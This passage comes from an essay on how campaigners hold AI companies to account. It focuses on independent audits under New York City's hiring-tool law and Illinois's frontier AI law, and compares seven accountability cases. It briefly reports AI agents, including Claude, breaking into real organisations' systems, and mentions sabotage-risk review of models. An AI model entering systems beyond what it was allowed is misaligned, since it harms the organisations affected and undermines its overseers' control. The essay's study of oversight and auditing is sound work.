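The AI companies wrote most of the accounts of the 2026 break-ins themselves, and the outside investigators worked at their invitation. A legislature can instead require a company to undergo an independent audit. An audit could give campaigners evidence of conduct that outsiders cannot see, which is what they most often lack when they try to hold an AI company to its word. For example, an auditor could inspect how a developer guards its model weights and report whether it keeps its security promises, without publishing anything that would help a thief.

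New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and Illinois will require annual audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. The results of the city's law so far are mostly discouraging.

### What decides the worth of an audit

The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with such a contract "internal", even one from an outside firm that the law requires the company to hire. External auditors, such as university researchers and campaign groups, have no such contract with the company and usually have little access. Auditors in legally required audits normally get more access than external auditors but are less independent.

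The best evidence on auditor payment comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

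Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may end up approving whatever they are shown. Brundage and colleagues list other possible funding sources, including insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy, but do not yet recommend any because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

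An auditor also needs specific criteria. Edmund Muskie's commission could clear Nestlé in 1988 because it read the company's promise narrowly, and an auditor checking a vaguely worded safety framework will have the same room for interpretation.

An auditor's level of access limits the questions they can answer. With what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and study the outputs, much as a customer can. Deeper access may include the model's written reasoning or its weights, and an auditor may also have access to training data, logs, internal documents and staff. The access an auditor needs depends on the promise being checked. To check whether a company spends a fifth of its computing power on safety research, an auditor needs its accounts, not the model's weights.

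Campaigners can use only what becomes public. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted one to everyone else. An auditor who has read both versions can say whether the redactions are reasonable.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that score, rank or classify people applying for jobs or promotions in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer can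 still choose and pay the auditor.

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The auditor calculates it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. These rows come from an invented example in the city's rules.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
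|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

White men have the highest rate, so the ratio for Black men is 42.0 divided by 52.2, or about 0.81. American employment lawyers often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. The ratio for the 17 Native American women is just below 0.8, but it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them.

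Because small groups produce unstable ratios, the rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable for a single audit, but if auditors do it across hundreds of employers, nobody may ever report how these tools treat Native American applicants.

Pooling data can also hide bias. In the city's example, a vendor combines data from several employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that this blurs the differences between positions. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. The disfavoured sex has an impact ratio of 0.6 in each job. In the pooled data, the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1 and no disparity appears.

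The law's most important gap is that it sets no minimum ratio. The city's rules include a second invented example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer who posted that result could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The law requires evidence but no commitment to act on it, whereas safety pledges gave campaigners a commitment with little evidence of practice.

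The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Most employers lease their tools from a vendor, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the software. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from hiring records alone, but the ratio doesn't explain why the tool favors one group.

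### Who decides whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how their recruiters treat the output. Only the employer knows how its recruiters do this, so in practice the employer decides whether the law applies.

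*Null Compliance* (2024) found that a missing audit on an employer's website doesn't prove that the employer is breaking the law. The employer may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. Outsiders can therefore count only the employers that comply.

### Searching 391 employers for audits

*Null Compliance* tested what a determined job seeker could find. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 from 511 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked everything the students had found.

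The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The students submitted no applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and other employers may behave differently.

Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them and two supplied audits the students had overlooked. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

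Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that threshold. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that employers mainly publish favorable audits.

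Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. The maximum penalty for each violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination suit can cost much more. A lawyer may reasonably conclude that withholding the audit is cheaper than handing it to a future plaintiff. *Null Compliance* recommends that such a law cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score, and that employers file their audits in one public collection.

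### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mostly in response to complaints. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

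The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits. The comparison therefore left out employers that had published nothing, the ones a regulator would most want to ask about.

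The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. But because it acts only on complaints and rarely receives any, it is unlikely to see much evidence either way. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells the audits the law requires, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

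Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. Sam Levine, the department's commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He can issue subpoenas, so the department may be able to ask employers how they weigh a tool's score instead of accepting their view that the law does not apply.

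### Illinois, New York and California

The state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, cover large developers as companies, so it is harder for a developer to argue that it falls outside their definitions. Only Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit.

| | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2027, audits from 2028 | January 2027 | January 2026 |
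| Published safety framework and transparency reports | Required | Required | Required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Dropped | None |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | None | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

New York's original RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire a third party each year to check their compliance and publish a redacted report. Lawmakers removed this requirement while bringing the act into line with California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's law does not require third-party audits, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the state's working group on AI policy had recommended them.

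In both states, developers must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. That still helps campaigners a little, because the company can't then imply that outside testing took place.

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. The law also requires that the auditor be competent and be checked for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These rules resemble New York City's, and both leave the auditor dependent on the client for next year's contract.

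Auditors get better access in Illinois than in New York City. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, although it may set security and confidentiality rules, according to Wilson Sonsini. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, Carahsoft reports. An auditor in Illinois could therefore settle some disputes that outsiders cannot, such as the one over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended partly on internal tests.

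The weak point of these audits is their criteria. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor checks compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, and each developer writes its own framework. The law specifies what a framework must cover, including how the developer secures the weights of unreleased models and ensures that its staff follow the framework, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But, as in California, a developer can weaken its commitments as long as it publishes a justification. The audits should catch a company that ignores its framework, but probably not one that follows an undemanding framework.

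Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to obtain independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed by the start of 2026.

### Auditing developers against their own frameworks

It is unclear whether there will be enough competent auditors by Illinois's 2028 deadline. Brundage and colleagues concluded in a December 2025 review of outside assessment that full audits of frontier developers did not yet exist. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Those who received a model before its release usually had a few weeks with it at most, and sometimes only days. They estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models.

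They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which was the best practice in 2025, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first audits to reach this level. At the second, which they recommend as the next goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the company as a whole. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is technically feasible yet. An Illinois auditor who reports in 2028 that a developer substantially complied will probably be working at the first or second level, so campaigners should ask how much of that conclusion depends on the developer's own claims.

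Brundage and colleagues also found that companies' claims were often too vague to verify. Zhu compared successive frameworks and found that most changes to existing commitments weakened them, which suggests that this problem may grow. Developers also keep changing their systems, so a report can be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, and serious incidents to trigger a new review. The Illinois audits are annual, but developers released several new models in 2026.

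Several people behind these proposals work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies and would gain work from a legal duty to audit. Their account of how little access evaluators get is still credible because it exposes the limits of their own past work.

### Which audits led to change

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators and others. Only some led to the kinds of consequence the researchers were looking for, such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new policy.

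Outside researchers carried out the best-known successful audit. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photo. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, after all three companies had released new versions, and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

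The comparison suggests that naming a company and publishing a result it can reproduce puts pressure on it that its competitors do not face. The companies weren't chosen at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The promise was also unusually easy to test, because anyone could pay to use the products and a wrong answer was obvious.

In Idaho, disclosing the Medicaid formula mattered because a judge could act on the errors it exposed. But New York City's audits rarely identify a failure, and the local law doesn't require employers to act on even a very poor ratio. The audits may still work indirectly. *Null Compliance* suggests that the law is most likely to change employers' conduct by making them reconsider whether they need the tools, as the company that stopped using them in the city apparently did. Whether applicants benefit depends on the human recruiters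 who replace the software, whose decisions nobody audits.

An audit therefore seems to need a failing result that the public can understand and somebody with the power or the wish to act on it. The Illinois law, SB 315, provides for public reports, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If the attorney general does nothing with a critical report, campaigners can use it to shame the developer or to lobby for a stricter law, but they can't sue under SB 315.

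### What insiders, regulators and testers can establish

Without an audit, campaigners can sometimes learn what a company does from its staff, who can reveal things an auditor might not think to ask about, such as a warning that managers ignored. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, told the New York City Council that the industry's approach was "extremely reckless" and that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Testimony like this is powerful symbolic politics because the speaker has given up a job to deliver it. It is weaker evidence for accountability politics because Coxon's forecast is a judgement, and campaigners would need documents or a first-hand account of a particular breach to prove a broken promise.

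Insiders also know only their own part of a company and risk their careers by speaking. The Illinois law lowers that risk. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers must let staff report concerns anonymously, give those staff monthly updates and send directors a quarterly summary. Employees can also call a hotline run by the attorney general. These reports stay inside the company or with the state, so the public may never hear of them, but an auditor who could read them would know what to examine.

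Regulators can force a company to hand over records, which neither insiders nor campaigners can do. Canada's privacy commissioner, for example, used an inquiry to check what the national police had said about their Clearview searches. Unlike an annual audit, an inquiry normally starts only after something has gone wrong. It also needs a regulator with the money and will to pursue it, and New York City's department had little of either. Many inquiries end in a settlement that leaves the evidence unpublished.

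Outside testers need nobody's permission if the product is public. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An applicant had exposed the practice by reapplying with the same details but a later date of birth and getting an interview. A bias audit under Local Law 144 would not have shown the problem, because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity. But outside testers can't examine a developer's unreleased models or internal security this way. Testing may also break a company's terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for people who do it in good faith.

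### The World Bank's inspection panel

Campaigners may also be able to get an audit where none exists. In the 1980s the World Bank lent money for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river in western India, which was going to displace tens of thousands of people. Villagers along the river and their allies abroad argued that the Bank was ignoring its own policies on resettlement and the environment. In 1991, under pressure from the campaign, the Bank appointed an independent review led by Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme. In 1992 the review found that the Bank had broken its policies, and India gave up the rest of the loan the next year.

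The campaigners had shown that the problem went beyond one dam, and members of the US Congress, which helps to fund the World Bank, wanted a permanent check on the Bank. In September 1993 the Bank's board created the Inspection Panel. Two or more people who say a project has harmed them because the Bank broke its own rules can ask the panel to investigate. The first request concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from that project in 1995.

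In Keck and Sikkink's terms, the panel was a change of procedure, the third stage of influence. It made later accountability campaigns easier because villagers no longer had to persuade the Bank to appoint a special review. The panel can't order compensation, and it is not fully independent, because the Bank pays for it and the Bank's board appoints its three members and must approve each investigation. But members may not have worked for the Bank in the two years before their appointment and can never work for it afterwards, so they have no future job there to protect, whereas an auditor under the Illinois law will normally hope for another contract.

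The World Bank's Inspection Panel judges the Bank against its own policies, much as an Illinois auditor will judge a developer against the developer's own framework. The panel's advantage is that people living beside a dam can start an inspection themselves, whereas the Illinois audits will follow a yearly schedule.

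## The seven cases compared: who held the facts and what each tactic achieved

Most people harmed by an AI system have no one they can ask for an inspection, as people living beside a dam funded by the World Bank do. Campaigners in the seven cases had to get the facts in other ways.

| Case | Decisive fact | Who held it | How it came out | Main tactic | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
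| Grok's images | How many sexualised images it posted | Anyone who could collect X's public posts | Researchers sampled the posts | Information politics, then material leverage | Policy (the EU ban); behaviour in part |
| Teenagers and chatbots | What child and chatbot wrote; what the company knew | Families and companies had the chats; companies had the test records | Parents opened accounts and sued; companies released some figures | Symbolic politics, then leverage through courts | Behaviour at Character.AI; procedure at OpenAI |
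| Clearview | Whose faces it had copied and who searched them | Clearview and its customers | Reporters, a leaked client list, access requests | Leverage politics | Behaviour in part in the US; no change by the company in the EU |
| Idaho's formula | How it set budgets and how often it erred | The health department | Court order | Accountability politics | Behaviour in part: old budgets restored, no new system |
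| Safety pledges | Whether companies keep them | The companies | Mostly it has not; outsiders compared documents and wrote letters | Accountability politics | Procedure, at Google |
| Agents' break-ins | That models had entered real systems | The developers | Developers' reports, a government tester, the press | Information politics, then a lawsuit | Stated positions |
| Required audits | How hiring tools treat each group; whether developers follow their frameworks | Employers, vendors and developers | Legal duty to publish, which few employers met in New York City | Information politics in New York City; accountability politics in Illinois | Procedure |

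The last column is a judgement, because most of these changes had several causes. It also favours older cases. The Idaho plaintiffs have had 14 years to get results, while campaigners against the break-ins have had less than five months.

Campaigners got furthest where somebody outside the company already had part of the evidence, as with Grok and the chatbots, or where a court could order its release, as in Idaho. They changed least where the company alone decided what to publish. Clearview is an exception, because regulators in North America and Europe knew what it did by 2021, but it changed its conduct mainly where a court could reach its assets. Having the facts therefore seems to help a good deal but not to be enough, though the seven cases differ in too many other ways to prove this.

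### How far each tactic depends on withheld facts

Information politics depends most on facts that companies withhold. Accountability politics comes next, because it needs evidence of what a company does. Leverage politics depends less on withheld facts, and symbolic politics least. Every tactic has exceptions, and campaigners can use some of them.

In information politics, the evidence campaigners need depends on the claim they want to make. One picture or transcript is enough to show that something happened. To say how often it happens, they also need a total to divide by. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could estimate a rate for Grok because both the pictures and their total number, 4.6 million, were public. The families suing OpenAI can count lawsuits but not the harmful conversations that never led to one. To show that a company knew about a danger, campaigners nearly always need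 its internal records.

In accountability politics, campaigners can usually point to a public commitment but lack public evidence of whether the target is keeping it. They overcame this problem when a breach would be visible, as with X's limits on Grok, or when the target owed them an explanation, as Idaho and Google did. Campaigners who help draft future pledges could ask for promises that would be visibly broken if breached, along with a duty to explain.

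A government or court that presses a company needs only the evidence its own rules require. Indonesia blocked Grok 12 days before the 3 million estimate came out, whereas Ofcom would first have had to convince a court. Once it has that evidence, the result depends mainly on how exposed the company is to pressure. Leverage can also bring out new facts, as the Idaho injunction did, but a company can often prevent that by settling, as Character.AI did.

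Parents could start a campaign with the messages they found in a child's account, so symbolic politics can begin without the company's help. But it needs someone who knows they were harmed. Most people in Clearview's database don't know they are there, job applicants rarely learn that software rejected them, and two of the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing. A company that keeps such facts to itself can leave a campaign without a victim to speak for it. The executives' warnings quoted in the non-profits' lawsuit are a weaker substitute, because they give the public nobody to sympathise with.

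### The same pattern in 43 disputes

Pi and colleagues' study of a wider set of AI disputes offers a check on this pattern. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and got 296 results. After adding cases from press reports and two earlier academic collections and removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept only cases in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped at 43, when further cases added nothing new to their categories. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, which they settled by finding more evidence.

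The organisations under challenge responded in six ways, all of which also appear in the seven cases.

| Response | Example from the 43 disputes | Example from the seven cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada said its chatbot was a separate legal entity | xAI blamed users for their requests |
| Deny or play down the harm | The robotaxi company Cruise left out key details when it reported that a car had dragged a pedestrian | Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images |
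| Restrict who can complain, or where | The city of São Paulo said data protection law did not cover its metro cameras | Clearview said the GDPR did not apply to it |
| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" | OpenAI said ChatGPT had urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times |
| Keep the evidence secret | Non-disclosure agreements stopped elected officials from telling residents about a planned data centre | Idaho called its formula a trade secret |
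| Concede a little, or late | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing its care algorithm | Idaho has still not replaced its formula |

Secrecy is only one of the six responses, and an organisation can use the other five when everybody knows the facts, which fits the Clearview case. The list leaves out rewriting the promise, an important response by AI developers. The study would probably have missed it, because a company that quietly edits its own policy may not be responding to a demand.

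Pi and colleagues found that five factors shaped how the disputes went:

- whether the harm was tangible and traceable to someone
- whether the challengers formed a coalition and attracted public attention
- what giving way would cost the organisation, and whether it had an alternative ready
- whether anybody could enforce a decision against it
- how the challengers defined the problem

Most of these conditions resemble those that Keck and Sikkink set out in 1998, such as a short causal story, a dense network and a vulnerable target. A ready alternative is a useful addition to their list. In 2020 the British government quickly dropped its exam-grading algorithm partly because it could use teachers' assessments instead. The same factor helps explain why Character.AI and OpenAI treated minors differently.

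Four of the disputes ended within a year: those over the British exam grades, Stanford University's algorithm for allocating Covid vaccines, an American eating-disorder charity's chatbot, and the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda. In each, the harm was immediate, somebody was clearly responsible and an alternative was easy to adopt. The people affected could see the bad result for themselves, so they could start a campaign without the organisation's files.

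Pi and colleagues conclude that strength in one factor cannot make up for the lack of another. They compare the writers' lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated books with the European campaign against Clearview. Both had well-documented harm and an active coalition, but only the writers had a court that could make the company pay, and they won a $1.5 billion settlement. The rule may be slightly too strict, since the Idaho lawyers were able to begin their case despite missing evidence by arguing about fair procedure.

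The study relies on public sources, so it leans towards disputes that attracted publicity, as the researchers acknowledge. If a company keeps a harm secret, nobody disputes it and it cannot enter the sample. Claude's break-in in January 2026, for example, could not have appeared on any public list until Anthropic disclosed it that September. Any comparison of known disputes, including this one of seven cases, therefore understates how well secrecy protects companies. The 43 cases also cannot show what share of challenges succeed, because the researchers chose them for variety.

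Some of the unsuccessful campaigns were well publicised. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major laboratory announced a pause in response. Pi and colleagues group the letter with the dispute over facial recognition in São Paulo's metro and with staff protests against Project Nimbus, under which Google provides cloud services to the Israeli government. They argue that in all three cases the harm was mostly still to come and the demand threatened something the organisation considered essential.

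Better access to company files would probably not have made the pause letter succeed, because the laboratories were openly training larger models. Its supporters lacked someone with power over the laboratories who was willing to use it. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit of November 2026 are asking for something similar, but they can point to break-ins that have already happened, and they can ask a judge. Their demand still threatens the companies' business as much as the letter's did.

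Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigns of this kind first build up evidence, for instance through coordinated requests under the US Freedom of Information Act. That law covers federal agencies, not private companies, so it would help against a developer only where an agency already held the records.

The two scales also measure different things. Pi and colleagues count the pause letter among the cases with minimal or unresolved outcomes. The letter would probably reach the first stage on Keck and Sikkink's scale, because it got politicians and newspapers discussing a pause. Idaho falls in the same group as the letter because the new system never came, although thousands of people got their old budgets back.

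### Objections to the typology

The four categories overlap. Virginia combined three tactics when it sued X, comparing the company's promises with its practice, publicising the evidence and asking a court for money. This makes it hard to count how often campaigners use each tactic, and another reader could reasonably list Idaho under leverage. The overlap matters less when deciding what evidence a campaign needs, because one can consider the evidence for the promise, the publicity and the pressure separately.

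Another objection is that Keck and Sikkink worked mainly from campaigns against states. Bob (2009) writes in *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise* that the successes scholars have studied mostly share three features: the offender is a state, the abuse involves death, torture or discrimination, and the causal chain is short. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito point out in *Transnational Advocacy Networks* that campaigners have since made multinational companies central targets. The Nestlé boycott shows that the tactics could work on a company before 1998. But a company can leave in ways a government cannot. Clearview left Canada, the association that owned Idaho's assessment manual gave up the state as a customer, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy.

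The typology is least useful for explaining pressure that campaigners apply themselves. A boycott fits leverage politics only if shoppers as a group count as the more powerful actor. Workers' refusal fits even less well. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a US military contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. The employees did not need a powerful ally because the company depended on them. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) attributes such successes to a shared culture and the bargaining power that comes from scarce skills. That power has limits, since Google's contract for Project Nimbus prevents the company from withdrawing its services.

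Withholding labour or custom would be a sensible fifth tactic to add. Workers often know facts that outsiders can't get, so company secrecy is less of an obstacle when they use this tactic.

Damages suits fit under leverage, but the five stages of influence don't cover compensation. Pi and colleagues count payments to individuals separately from changes to a system or policy, and found that an organisation may make one without the other. Arkansas made back payments to people whose home-care hours its algorithm had cut, but resisted an audit. Character.AI restricted minors' access before any family's case had ended.

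Companies also campaign, and the four tactics describe their campaigns fairly well. When xAI sued its own users, it gave the public a causal story that held those users responsible for the harm. OpenAI used information politics when it published how often ChatGPT had urged Adam Raine to seek help, and it had the advantage of holding the full record. Bob criticises scholars for concentrating on states that oppose new rights and overlooking organised opponents outside government. The company campaigns are a good reason to apply the typology to both sides of a dispute.

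### What has changed since 1998

*Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (2025), by Hall, Reiners and colleagues, reviews two decades of research on advocacy. It adds private law firms, digital campaign groups and illiberal organisations to the familiar charities and social movements. Conservative campaigners have copied progressive methods. CitizenGo, which organises online petitions, says it has 18 million members, and it spent $32.7 million on campaigns against what it calls gender ideology in Europe between 2008 and 2018.

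Law firms have been especially important in the AI cases. Bob describes large human rights organisations as gatekeepers, because a grievance rarely gets international attention until one of them takes it up. India's 160 million Dalits, formerly called Untouchables, waited decades for that attention. In the chatbot campaign, law firms were the gatekeepers because they decided which families' stories reached a court. Birhane and colleagues also found that audits by civil society groups often have their effect through legal action.

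Governments have also made cross-border campaigning harder. Over the last three decades, more than 130 countries have increasingly repressed non-governmental organisations, mostly through laws and funding rules rather than violence, according to Hall and colleagues. Amnesty International had to stop working in India after the government froze its bank accounts in 2020. Groups under such pressure are less likely to use the boomerang pattern or shame their governments, because officials can present foreign allies as a threat to national sovereignty. Six of the seven AI cases depended mainly on courts, regulators or campaigners in North America and Europe, so they may be a poor guide to places where complaining to foreigners is dangerous.

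Argentine activists in the 1970s used the boomerang to seek Washington's help against their own government. Foreign AI campaigners who used it needed help against firms in the United States, because most of the leading AI companies are American. The Habib family found that help in a Californian court, but European regulators trying to restrain X face pressure from the US administration to do less.

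Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito describe another variation, in which groups in several countries press their own governments at the same time. Latin American organisations did this to defend the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The European complaints against Clearview in May 2021 were similar, except that each group went to its own data protection regulator.

Digital tools have made outside monitoring much cheaper. Environmental groups use satellites and drones to watch for deforestation and illegal fishing, and Amnesty's student volunteers check videos of abuses. The count of Grok's images is the same kind of monitoring. These methods rely on visible traces, so they don't help with a company's unreleased models or test results.

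### Two cautions about information politics

Campaigners do not always report most on the worst abuses. *Transnational Information Politics* (2005), by Ron, Ramos and Rodgers, counted the 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases that Amnesty published on individual countries between 1986 and 2000, and tested what predicted the numbers for 148 countries. A country one step worse on a five-point scale of political terror received about 80% more press releases, other things being equal. One extra article about its abuses in each of *The Economist* and *Newsweek* was also associated with about 24% more press releases.

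Amnesty also issued more press releases about wealthier countries, and the number it issued about a country in one year predicted the number the next year. It issued more about the United States than about any other country. Of the ten countries with the deadliest wars, only Rwanda was among those Amnesty covered most.

Amnesty's staff told Ron and colleagues that they did this partly because powerful countries set an example for others. One manager also said that the group used some of the money it raised through work on high-profile countries to fund work on less visible ones. Amnesty and the press also influenced each other, so news coverage was partly a result of Amnesty's own work.

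Campaigners on AI have similar reasons to concentrate on famous companies. PauseAI chose Google partly because its AI lab is in London. A tally of complaints therefore reflects a company's fame and openness as well as its conduct, and a little-known company that supplies software to police forces or welfare offices may not appear in it.

The other caution, from Sikkink's *The Information Paradox* (2018), is that successful information politics can make a campaign look like a failure, because people who see more evidence of abuse may conclude that abuse is increasing. Researchers can make the same mistake when they turn activists' reports into scores. On the five-point terror scale, where higher scores are worse, Brazil averages 3 for the later years of military rule and the transition, and 4 for the democratic period since, even though a Brazilian government report found no disappearances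 after 1985.

Sikkink's first reason is that monitors could work more safely under democracy and so learned more. Her second is that they had begun to count police killings of criminal suspects and the state's failure to prosecute landowners' gunmen, while earlier reports had concentrated on political opponents. The political scientist Christopher Fariss built a model that corrects for this widening standard. In it, countries that ratified the UN Convention against Torture protected human rights better, whereas the uncorrected scores could suggest the opposite.

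She suggests that activists rely less on publishing reports and more on leverage, and study which campaigns have worked. This advice suits the European campaign against Clearview, where another report on the database would add little. It suits campaigning on the safety pledges less well, because campaigners still lack basic facts about whether companies keep them.

Counts of AI incidents can be misread in the same way. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old records, so the number on record rose without any new ones happening. It will probably rise again once the reporting duties in New York and Illinois begin, even if models behave no worse. A low number may only mean that nobody looked hard, as happened with New York City's hiring audits. Comparing counts fairly over time requires a fixed definition of an incident and the total number of runs, which usually only the developer or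 the deployer knows.
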